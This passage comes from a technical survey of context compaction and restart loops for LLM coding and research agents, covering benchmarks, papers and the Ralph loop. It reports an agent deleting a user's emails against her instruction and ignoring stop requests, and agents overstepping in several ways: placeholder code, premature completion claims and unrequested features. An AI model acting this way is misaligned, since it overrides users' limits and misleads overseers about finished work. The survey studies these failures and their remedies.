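| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 57.5% ($0.04) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 52.1% ($0.09) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

SelfCompact beat the fixed threshold by about 4.5 to 5 points with every model. Nearly all of the advantage came from hard questions. SelfCompact led by 5 to 20 points on the hardest two fifths, and the methods did about equally well on the easy ones.

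In the paper's table, SelfCompact cost much less than no compaction, but it cost more than the fixed threshold with two of the three models and about the same with the third. These results don't support the abstract's claim that SelfCompact matches or beats fixed-interval summaries "at a fraction of the token cost".

Discarding everything except the question resembles a restart without a handoff file. For these agents, it scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than letting the context grow, but 1.8 to 3.3 points lower than summarizing at the same threshold.

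On competition math, four small Qwen models did best with SelfCompact in 11 of 12 comparisons. These tests produced the largest gain in the paper, 18.1 points, but that figure overstates the effect of timing because SelfCompact used about 93,000 tokens on average, while the agent without compaction stopped at about 16,000. Summaries at fixed intervals used nearly as many tokens as SelfCompact and gained 10.7 of those points.

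The math runs also show that a badly timed summary can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Li, Zhang and colleagues tracked one model's answers through 12 summaries at fixed intervals and found that they changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Skipping every summary when the current answer was already right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real harness could do this, because it would have to know the right answer, but SelfCompact reached only 45.5%, which leaves a lot of room for better timing.

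Letting the model choose when to summarize didn't help by itself. When the researchers removed the rubric but kept that choice, GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on the search questions fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed threshold. On the math problems, the accuracy of the model they tested fell from 45.5% to 40.9%.

The rubric may improve the summary as well as the timing of compaction. When the model decides to compress, its answer to the rubric stays in the context while it writes the summary. That answer quotes evidence that part of the problem is settled, which could lead to a better summary whenever compaction happens. SelfCompact also tended to compact before the context reached 30% of the window, so some of the gain may come from shorter contexts. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test a lower fixed threshold or use the rubric at fixed intervals, either of which would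 have helped check this. They also tested only open models, and suggest that stronger ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, may detect without a rubric that their context is degrading.

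## What a summary loses

A model that summarizes a conversation in a few percent of its length must choose what to keep without knowing what the remaining steps will need. Chen, Pan and colleagues, who built the *Slipstream* system, collected cases in which the model guessed wrong. One agent was looking for a first name that two people shared. It had partly verified Tom, the right answer, and had yet to check Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as open candidates, so the agent went on to Declan and never returned to Tom. In a coding task, an agent had removed all calls to a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary described the job as removing the function everywhere, and the agent then broke the code. About 90% of the failures in their runs were omissions, like the first case.

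A better summarizer would make fewer such mistakes, but it can't avoid them all. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Markelon and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on the length of a summary that must answer questions not yet known. Suppose an agent has read which of n software packages belong to some set, and may later need to check any one of them. There are 2ⁿ possible sets, and each needs a different summary, which takes at least n bits. If the summarizer knew which package would matter, one bit would be enough. In general, the minimum equals the "one-way communication complexity" of the possible questions, which is the number of bits one party must send so that another, who can't reply, can answer them. The length a summary needs therefore depends on how many different things the rest of the task might require. The theorem covers a single compaction, and repeated compaction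 remains an open problem.

In practice, agents can often look things up again, and many details never matter. How much compaction hurts is therefore an empirical question.

### Cutting successful runs and resuming them

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent still finishes a task after compaction. They started with 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs: 79 web research questions from BrowseComp, 96 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, and 25 workspace tasks with files and tools from a private collection. For each task, they cut one successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models summarized the history before the cut, and the agent resumed with that summary, the original task text and the files as they stood at the cut. Within each type of task, the same agent worked from every model's summaries,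 so differences between models come from the summaries.

| Summarizer | Research | Coding | Workspace | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9% | 75.0% | 24.0% | 52.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 43.2% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 56.7% |

The reference score without compaction is 100% because the benchmark includes only tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts. This selection makes the loss from compaction look larger than it is. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it three times in a row, so the agent would fail some of the selected tasks on a fourth attempt even without compaction.

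The step limit matters more. If the original run took T steps and the cut came after step b, the resumed agent gets only T − b steps, so it fails if it needs even one more step than the original run took after the cut. More than 90% of the failures on each type of task were runs that used up their steps. In another test, the agent began the coding tasks from scratch with about three quarters of the original steps and solved only 48.5% of them, although it had solved every one in all three screening runs. The main results lack the fair comparison, which is an agent that resumes with its full history under the same limit. The drop from 100% to 68.5% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the loss from compaction with the best summarizer.

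Chen, Chen and colleagues also asked for very short summaries, at 10% of the original length. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, so each summary had a few hundred tokens to work with. No ordinary harness would compact a history that short. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested conditions closer to normal use, forcing compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on models with million-token windows, and found that task scores barely changed. Compaction clearly can ruin a run, but it doesn't seem to do so often when the model is strong and compaction happens late, at least on benchmark tasks.

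In *CompAct-Bench*, research tasks get harder to resume the later the context is cut, while coding tasks get easier. To find out why, the researchers also resumed runs with no summary, which amounts to a restart without a handoff file.

| What the agent resumes with | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: task only | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Research: task and summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
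| Coding: task and original files | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding: task and edited files | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: task, edited files and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

A coding agent's edits remain in the project even if the summary omits them. At the latest cut, the edited files alone raised success from 15.6% to 71.9%, and the summary added another 14 points. At the earliest cut, the summary added nothing. In the research tasks, everything the agent had learned was in its context, so the summary had to include all of it. Each result is based on only about 30 tasks, but all twelve summarizers did best on coding at the latest cut, and eleven did worse on research at the latest cut than at the earliest.

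### What goes missing

To see what the summaries had lost, Chen, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the pieces of information needed to continue each task and compare each list with the summaries. The lists averaged 28 pieces per task and included facts, progress, constraints, and whether the agent had confirmed each idea, rejected it or left it open. The summaries kept 69.1% of these pieces, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

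Four kinds of error were common in failed runs. The shares below overlap, because one summary can contain several errors.

| Error in the summary | Runs that ended early | Runs that used up their steps |
|---|---|---|
| It omits an important fact | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| It reports progress wrongly or not at all | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| It states an open guess as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| It contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |

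When a summary left out an important fact, the agent was 18 points more likely to repeat work it had already done, which fits the large number of runs that ran out of steps. A guess stated as fact is more dangerous in ordinary use, where no step limit stops the agent and it may finish with a wrong answer. In the login repair, for example, a summary might turn "this test may be flaky" into "this test is flaky". These figures cover only failed runs. Without the same counts for successful runs, they don't show how much each error contributes to failure.

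Summarizing can also help. In one research task, the agent had searched for a certain literary critic for 145 steps and had no candidate left. It had not followed up two early search results that pointed to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol included both in its summary and marked the answer as unconfirmed, and the resumed agent verified it in three steps. The original run had needed another 49 steps. None of the other eleven summaries named the crucial article, but with ten of them the agent still usually found the answer, in 9 to 30 steps. An agent can evidently overlook useful evidence in a long history of failed searches, and rereading that history to write a summary gives the model a second chance to notice it.

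### Short summaries of long conversations

Summaries grow more slowly than the conversations they cover. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models (two Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) to summarize inputs of different lengths. As the input grew 48-fold, the average summary grew only about threefold.

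| Input (tokens) | Average summary (tokens) | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 981 | 47.9% |
| 16,384 | 2,087 | 12.7% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3.1% |

They attribute this to training data, from which models learn how long a summary usually is. They say models largely ignore requests for more detail, but their figures for gpt-oss-120B don't support this. On inputs of 96,000 tokens, a prompt for a "very detailed" summary produced four to five times as much text as a prompt for a concise one, though the detailed summary was still only about 4% of the input.

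The summaries also varied from run to run, and they varied more when the input was longer. Cim and colleagues had each model summarize the same text ten times. The standard deviation of the summary's length was 20% to 34% of the mean with 4,000 tokens of input, and 43% to 172% with 96,000 tokens. Average similarity in meaning between the ten summaries, where 1 means identical, was 0.65 to 0.83 with the shorter input and 0.47 to 0.62 with the longer one. Whether a long compaction keeps a particular fact therefore depends partly on chance. The models tested are older and smaller than those in most coding agents today, and newer ones may vary less.

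Cim and colleagues suggest dividing the history into blocks and summarizing them in parallel. Each call receives the conversation up to the end of its block but summarizes only that block, and the harness joins the results in order. With blocks of 4,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120B kept 12% to 34% of a 96,000-token history, depending on the prompt and the data. Smaller blocks led to more correct answers to questions about the history. They also produced longer summaries, which fill the new context sooner, so the gain may come simply from keeping more text.

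### Checking summaries against the next steps

With ordinary compaction, the harness cannot check whether a summary is good enough. Once the summary replaces the history, the agent acts on the summary, and its behavior looks consistent even if the summary is wrong.

*Slipstream* lets the agent continue with its full history while another call writes the summary. The agent takes two to four more steps before the summary is ready. A judge, by default the same model with a different prompt, then checks whether the summary supports the plan behind those steps and contains the facts they used. If it does, the harness replaces the earlier history with the summary and adds the new steps. If not, the judge identifies what is missing and the harness repairs the summary first.

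Chen, Pan and colleagues compared this with ordinary compaction at the same thresholds, using two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp. Runs also took 11% to 40% less time, because the agent no longer waited for summaries. Without the judge, the parallel summaries still saved most of that time, but accuracy was close to that of ordinary compaction, so the judge accounts for the accuracy gains. A judge with 2 or 3 billion parameters worked nearly as well.

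The coding tests compacted at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far below the thresholds of commercial agents, so each run produced more summaries that could go wrong. The check also only covers information the agent uses almost immediately. In the coding runs, 12% of the errors first appeared more than three steps after compaction, roughly where the checking window ends. If the summary dropped an instruction that matters 50 steps later, the check would miss it. It would also miss a mistake the agent made before compaction, because the agent's next steps depend on the same mistake.

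### Training models to write better summaries

Another approach is to use reinforcement learning to train the model to summarize. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices from successful attempts more likely. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues treat the summary as one of those choices. If the agent completes the task, training credits both its actions and the summaries it wrote along the way, so nobody has to define a good summary in advance.

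The weakness of this signal is that many steps separate a summary from the final result. Jiang, Brbic and Moor add a more direct one in *RECAP*. A good summary, on their account, leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. They measure the change as

D = Σ KL( π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history) ),

summed over the tokens that the agent writes between one compaction and the next. Here π(· | x) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens given the context x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two are identical. Training rewards summaries with a low D and also trains the agent's later actions to resemble what it would have done with the full history. Since the old behavior is the standard, *RECAP* rewards summaries that preserve the agent's mistakes as well as its sound decisions.

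The baselines in the table differ. *Slipstream* uses the same model with ordinary compaction at the default threshold. *CompactionRL* uses the model before the paper's training, also with compaction. *RECAP* uses a model already trained with compaction, but only on whether it completed the task. BrowseComp-Plus is a variant of BrowseComp, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of hard command-line tasks.

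| Method | Model | Test | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slipstream* | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| | | BrowseComp | 52.7% | 57.3% |
| | Seed-OSS-36B | SWE-bench Verified | 30.6% | 37.4% |
| | | BrowseComp | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| *CompactionRL* | GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% | 66.4% |
| | | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 26.2% |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 50.5% | 56.0% |
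| | | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| *RECAP* | Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| | | BrowseComp-Plus | 58.2% | 62.8% |

Better summaries explain only part of the *CompactionRL* gains. Li, Hou and colleagues trained another version of both models with compaction but without training them to write the summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, this version came within 1.5 and 1.9 points of the full method, so most of the improvement there came from practice at the tasks and at working from summaries. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, training the models to write summaries made a larger difference, 7.8 and 4.5 points. Claude Opus 5 rated the trained model's summaries at 3.52 out of 5, against 3.30 for a model trained without compaction. That gain is modest, but the summaries became longer and more detailed during the full training, while they became shorter in the version without summary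 training.

*RECAP* shows a similar pattern. Rewarding only the summaries lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus and raised it by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. The full gains appeared only when the method also trained the later actions. The same model, trained and tested without compaction in a 128,000-token window, scored 63.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified. With a window a quarter as long, *RECAP* scored 1.0 and 4.4 points lower. BrowseComp-Plus scores vary by up to 4 points between evaluation runs, so the 1.0-point gap is uncertain.

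It is also unclear how well such training carries over to other kinds of work. The developers of GLM 5.2 used *CompactionRL* in its training. In *CompAct-Bench*, its summaries were about average for coding but among the worst for research. The published *CompactionRL* experiments trained only on coding tasks. *CompAct-Bench* also had GLM 5.2 write summaries for a different agent, while *CompactionRL* trains a model to write summaries for itself.

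### When the summary drops an instruction

If a summary omits a fact, the agent can usually recover it by searching again or rereading a file, though this takes time. A restriction is harder to recover because it may not be recorded anywhere else, and the agent has no reason to look for it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails anyway, more than 200 according to TechBriefly (2026). Willison describes screenshots that show it continuing after three messages telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

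That is Yue's diagnosis, and no published log confirms it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, says only that she "believes" compaction was the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue says she had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new ones.

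Experiments show that the mechanism Yue described is real. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and nearly the same instruction, and compacted its context at 100,000 tokens. The user then said something like "continue", without approving any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted email in 30 sessions afterward. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the restriction and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't.

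When the user repeated the restriction right after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session the paper shows in detail, the summary dropped the restriction and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam. Repeating the restriction doesn't correct the changed task description.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 restrictions into long conversations, research runs and tool sessions. On average, only 17% survived compaction. Many of these contexts were artificial, and the chats consisted of well over a hundred unrelated conversations joined together, so a summarizer might reasonably treat an early restriction as out of date. But by default each restriction began with "For the rest of this session", and no summarizer kept more than 28.6% of the 126 restrictions that people had written in real bug reports.

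*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found the same weakness in real coding sessions. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. One likely reason is that a requested feature leaves traces in the code, the plan and the test results, while a restriction the agent obeys leaves none. Task scores can hold steady while restrictions disappear because most benchmarks check only what the agent built.

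### Keeping instructions out of the summary

The remedy is to store restrictions where compaction can't change them. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of cases, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a test with three of the models, none broke the rules when they were in the system message, which the harness keeps word for word, but the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were in an ordinary user message.

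GLM-5.1's good record came from its summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rules 53% of the time, compared with 7% when it used its own. Copying the rule back into the context after each compaction eliminated violations in all seven models and took about 47 tokens.

Chen's harness already had the rule identified, but in a real conversation the restrictions have to be found first. Wang and colleagues used a separate model call to extract them into a list, which the harness attached to every summary. More than 90% of the restrictions survived, and the agent followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. When the summarizer was only told to preserve restrictions, under 40% survived in the chats. A harness can also keep all user messages word for word, as OpenAI's compaction reportedly does, but this takes more space when users paste in long documents.

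A saved list can still miss a restriction, or keep one that the user has since withdrawn. In the email case, the agent should stop asking for permission once the user has approved the deletions, so the list has to record that approval too. The model may also fail to follow a restriction that is still in its context, as the 13 sessions with a repeated instruction show. The harness can block commands that can't be undone, such as the delete command, until the user confirms them, which works even if the model has lost the instruction.

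## How a restart loop works

In a restart loop, a script launches one agent after another with the same prompt. None of them gets a summary of the earlier conversation, so anything a later agent needs has to be in that prompt or in the project's files.

### One line of shell

Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, showed the technique to about 15 people at a meetup in June 2025, according to Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*. Huntley published it that July in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named after a slow-witted boy in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form it is one line for the Unix shell:

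```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

`while :` starts a loop that never ends. `cat PROMPT.md` reads a file of instructions, and the vertical bar passes the text to Claude Code as the user's message. Claude Code runs its ordinary agent loop to the end. The program then exits, its context disappears, and the shell starts again. Each pass rereads `PROMPT.md`, so a developer can edit the instructions for the next instance while the loop is running.

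A loop that runs overnight can't wait for someone to approve each command. The script that Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini published in February 2026 therefore uses the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. Carlini advises running the script only in a container, an isolated environment where a bad command can't damage the rest of the computer.

### The files and the rules

Huntley used the loop to build CURSED, a new programming language that was not in any model's training data. The project relied on four kinds of file.

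| File | What it contains | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| `PROMPT.md` | the instructions every instance receives | the developer |
| `specs/` | what the software should do, one topic per file | the agent, after a long conversation with the developer |
| `fix_plan.md` | unfinished work and known bugs, most important first | the agent, in every iteration |
| `AGENT.md` | how to build and run the project | the agent, when it learns a better command |

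The prompt points each instance to the specifications and the plan. The instance then chooses the most important item and works only on that. Huntley repeats the rule "one item per loop" several times, but allows more items once a project is going well. In the last CURSED prompt in the post, he asks for ten.

Before writing code, the agent has to search the codebase to check that the feature doesn't exist yet. After the change, it runs the tests for the part it worked on. Huntley calls such checks "back pressure", which includes anything that automatically rejects bad code, such as a compiler, a type checker or a security scanner. The checks must be fast, because every iteration waits for them. Rust's strict compiler catches many mistakes, but it is slow, and models often need several attempts to write Rust that compiles.

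When a test fails, a new instance has no record of why the test exists. Huntley therefore has the agent write a note next to each test explaining what the test checks and why that matters. Huntley found that these notes help later instances decide whether to fix, change or delete a test.

When the tests pass, the agent removes the finished item from the plan and commits the code and the plan together. A commit is a saved version in Git, the system most developers use to track changes. The commit gives the next instance a record of what changed and gives the developer a version to go back to.

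The plan is disposable. Huntley watched it closely while building CURSED and deleted it several times. To replace it, he runs the loop with a different prompt, in which he tells the agent to compare the code with the specifications and list what is missing. He also warns the agent in that prompt that the existing plan "may be incorrect".

The main prompt tends to grow because Huntley adds a rule whenever the agent does something wrong. The CURSED prompt has about two dozen numbered instructions, including three on how to handle bugs. Huntley compares the rules to warning signs in a playground and says the agent eventually thinks only about the signs, at which point it is time for a new prompt.

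### Why Huntley discards the context

Huntley estimated that an agent had about 170,000 tokens to work with, and that results got worse as it used more of them. In an earlier post, Huntley had written that Claude 3.7's output quality dropped at 147,000 to 152,000 tokens, well short of the advertised 200,000. Giving each instance a single item keeps its token use far below that range.

Huntley also wants every instance to start from the same material, including the full plan and specifications. A summary can't guarantee this because its content varies from one compaction to the next. The description of a later interview, Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, lists avoiding compaction among the topics Huntley covers.

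Each instance has to load the specifications again, which Huntley concedes is wasteful. If the prompt, specifications and plan total 20,000 tokens, they take up about 12% of a 170,000-token budget, and 50 iterations load a million tokens of mostly identical text.

To save space in its own context, the main agent gives bulky jobs to subagents, which are separate instances with their own contexts. Each returns only a short result, such as whether the tests passed. Huntley's prompt allows up to 500 subagents for searching and writing files, but only one for building and testing, because hundreds of simultaneous builds would interfere with each other.

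The 170,000-token figure applies to models from mid-2025. An agent using a current model could probably complete several items before its context became a problem.

### Three iterations of a small project

Suppose a developer wants a small login service. The specification requires login tokens that expire after an hour, an account lock after five wrong passwords, and a record of failed logins. A planning run has put these three items in `fix_plan.md`, and the developer starts the loop.

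| Iteration | What the instance reads | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prompt, specification, plan with three items | writes the token code and its tests, which fail until it works out how to start the test database | a commit; a plan with two items; the database command in `AGENT.md` |
| 2 | the same prompt and specification, the shorter plan, `AGENT.md`, the token code | starts the database at once, adds the account lock, and notices that old tokens still work on a locked account | a commit; a plan with the failed-login record and the new bug |
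| 3 | the same prompt and specification, the new plan, `AGENT.md`, the code so far | decides the bug is more urgent than the record, fixes it and runs the tests | a commit; a plan with one item |

The second instance benefits from what the first learned about the database, but it has no record of how many commands the first tried before finding the right one. The third has to reproduce the bug from a one-line description. Any design the first instance considered and rejected is lost unless a comment or commit message mentions it.

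If each instance starts with 12,000 tokens and takes 20 steps of 2,000 tokens, its context ends at 52,000 tokens. A single session that did all three items would end at 12,000 + 3 × 40,000 = 132,000 tokens.

A fourth instance adds the record of failed logins and empties the plan. But the shell cannot detect that the work is finished, so it launches a fifth instance with the same instruction to choose the most important thing to build.

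### Task lists and an end to the loop

The developer Ryan Carson published a version that can stop. Its script, *Ralph*, works from `prd.json`, a list of small features named after the "product requirements document" it comes from. Each feature has a field called `passes`, which starts as false. An iteration works like this:

1. The agent picks the most important feature that doesn't pass yet and implements it.
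2. It runs the type checker and the tests, and commits the code if they succeed.
3. It sets `passes` to true and adds what it learned to `progress.txt`.

When every feature passes, the agent prints an agreed completion phrase, and the script exits. It also exits after a maximum number of iterations, ten by default. The agent sets the `passes` fields itself, so the loop can end too early if the tests are weak.

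Each feature must fit in one context window. Carson's instructions give "add a filter dropdown to a list" as a suitable size and "add authentication" as too big. If a feature changes the user interface, the agent also has to open the page in a browser and check that the feature works.

*Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) lists four ways information reaches the next instance: the commit history, the progress log, the task list and AGENTS.md, a file of project conventions and known traps. Many coding tools load AGENTS.md automatically but may not load `progress.txt`, so Osmani advises developers to check that the agent receives it. The files also need pruning, since every note the agent loads adds to the context.

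Anthropic arrived at a similar design in November 2025. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes two problems that arose when Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a short request, such as building a clone of the claude.ai website, and worked across many context windows with compaction available. Claude often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, a new instance would see how much already existed and declare the job done.

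Anthropic's solution gives the first session, called the initializer, a different prompt from later sessions. The initializer writes a script called `init.sh`, a progress log and an initial commit, and expands the user's request into a list of features. The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 features, all marked as failing. One was "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", with five steps for checking it in the running application. Each later session makes some progress on the list, updates the log, and must leave the code tidy enough for another developer to start a new feature right away. Agents also tested their work in a real browser with tools such as Puppeteer, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025).

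The feature list deals with both problems. It gives each session a small piece of work, and a new instance that finds a lot of finished code can also see which features still fail. But the initializer expanded the user's single-sentence request for a clone into 200 requirements. If the initializer misunderstood that request, every later session works from the misunderstanding.

### A C compiler from nearly 2,000 sessions

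Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the largest well-documented restart loop. In February 2026, Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler from scratch. Each ran in its own container, inside a shell loop much like Huntley's. Every new session began without context and oriented itself using README and progress files that earlier sessions had kept up to date.

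An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, so that two agents wouldn't do the same work. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another. No agent directed the others, and each picked what seemed to be the next obvious problem. Agents that got stuck on a bug often kept a list of the approaches that had failed.

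| | |
|---|---|
| Duration | two weeks |
| Sessions | nearly 2,000 |
| Input tokens | 2 billion |
| Output tokens | 140 million |
| Cost | just under $20,000 |
| Result | 100,000 lines of Rust |

A session cost about $10 on average. The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, along with programs such as SQLite and Redis. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

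Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests, because an agent working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it's the wrong one. The test program printed only a few lines and wrote the rest to log files to avoid filling the agent's context. It also had a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, since agents have no sense of time and would otherwise spend hours running them.

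Parallel work stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Because this was one big task, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random selection with Claude's compiler, so different agents ran into different bugs.

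The compiler couldn't produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it used GCC for that step. Its own assembler and linker still had bugs. The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even when GCC's optimizations were all turned off. Toward the end, new features and bug fixes often broke something that had worked before. Carlini added stricter automatic checks, but couldn't fix all of these problems and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

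The project shows that agents can build a large program when only files and commits carry over between sessions. It doesn't show that clean contexts were better, because Carlini didn't try the same project with compaction. The model clearly made a large difference, since Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big project.

### What goes wrong

An agent may write a feature that already exists because its search used different words from the code and found nothing. Huntley calls this the technique's "Achilles' heel". A restart makes it more likely, because an agent that had written the first version earlier in the same context could still see it there. Huntley added an instruction not to assume that something is missing. Carlini also saw agents rewriting existing functions, and gave one of the 16 agents the job of merging duplicates.

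Agents also write placeholders, code that compiles but does little or nothing. Huntley's prompt forbids them in capital letters, but agents have sometimes ignored it. A later instance may mistake a placeholder for finished work, so Huntley runs extra planning passes to find placeholders and put them back on the list.

Sometimes the developer wakes up to a project that no longer compiles, and the loop can't repair it. Restarting doesn't help, because each new instance gets the same broken files. Early in CURSED's development, the list of compilation errors once filled Claude's whole context window. Huntley gave the list to Google's Gemini and had it write a repair plan. The other option is to return to an earlier commit and lose the work done since then.

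A loop that runs for too long starts adding things nobody asked for. Huntley calls this "overbaking", though he finds some of the unplanned behavior "quite nice". Dex gives the example of support for post-quantum cryptography. Huntley's post doesn't explain why this happens, but the prompts are a likely cause. Under them, every instance has to find something important to build, even when little is left. The planning prompt also lets the agent write specifications for library modules it considers missing, so the agent can extend the documents that are supposed to limit its work.

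Bad specifications also cause trouble. Dex wrote half a page about a personal productivity app, then had one loop turn it into specifications and another build the app, without reading the specifications or the code. The result was poor, and the specifications were "way off base". Dex concluded that the technique doesn't suit projects where the developer is still exploring what to build.

Another of Dex's loops spent six hours bringing a company's code into line with a new style guide. The team mostly liked the result, but other changes to the code soon conflicted with it, and the team never merged it. Dex now runs such loops once a night and merges one small change at a time.

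Huntley recommends the technique for new projects, where he expects it to get about 90% of the way, but would not use it on an existing codebase. It may also suit translating a program into another language, because the original shows exactly what the new version should do. *RepoMirror* (2026) reports that a team at a hackathon used simple loops to port six codebases overnight, made about 1,100 commits and spent roughly $800 in total.

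### How widely developers use such loops

By 2026 the idea had spread well beyond Huntley's script. Carson's version had 17,715 stars on GitHub, according to the plugin directory page *snarktank/ralph*. Claude Code gained a command for recurring runs in March, and in June developers began to call the design of such systems "loop engineering". The term covers more than restart loops. *The Coming Loop* explains that when an agent stops, some harnesses start a fresh session and others continue the old one.

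*Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,487 actively maintained open-source projects for loops that start agents automatically and confirmed such loops in 217 of them (0.59%). In 180 of these, events in the project triggered the loop. Most of those loops reviewed proposed code changes, which is quite different from building software item by item. The study found no committed file that kept a loop's progress from one run to the next.

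These numbers are weak evidence of how many people use Ralph loops. A loop run on a developer's own computer leaves no configuration in the project for a search to find. The projects in the study were established ones, where Huntley advises against the technique. The study also covered only each project's main branch, and Carson's script works on a separate branch.

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, examined 50 loops from a public collection to see how their designers had built them.

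| Feature | Share of the 50 loops |
|---|---|
| A fixed test or rule is the main check on the work | 70% |
| Another model's opinion is the main check | 22% |
| A person starts the loop | 78% |
| The design pays real attention to lasting memory | 32% |

Most of these designers shared Huntley's preference for automatic checks, but few put as much into handoff files. Macedo calls the Ralph loop "the purest case" of keeping all progress on disk, which makes it unusual in this collection. Macedo alone classified the loops, and the collection isn't a random sample.

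Neither study measured whether loops work better than ordinary sessions. Lulla and colleagues found that the large claims made for loops rest on anecdotes and developers' own figures. They also found reports from practitioners of loops that never finish a repair, checkers that approve everything, and one loop that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. They plan a controlled experiment that varies the agent's goal, the automatic feedback it gets and how its questions are answered, but the experiment won't compare fresh contexts with compacted ones.

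## Designs that mix restarting and compacting

Many agents combine parts of both designs. Some repeatedly resend the same prompt, as a restart loop does, but keep the old conversation. Others compact so thoroughly that the agent continues from little more than a page of notes. These designs differ in who writes the text that the next context receives, how long that text is, and whether the agent receives the original instructions again, word for word.

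In a Ralph loop, the developer writes the prompt, earlier instances write most of the notes, and every new instance gets the prompt word for word. With ordinary compaction, the agent writes a summary of its own work, and only some harnesses also keep the user's original request.

### Anthropic's Ralph plugin

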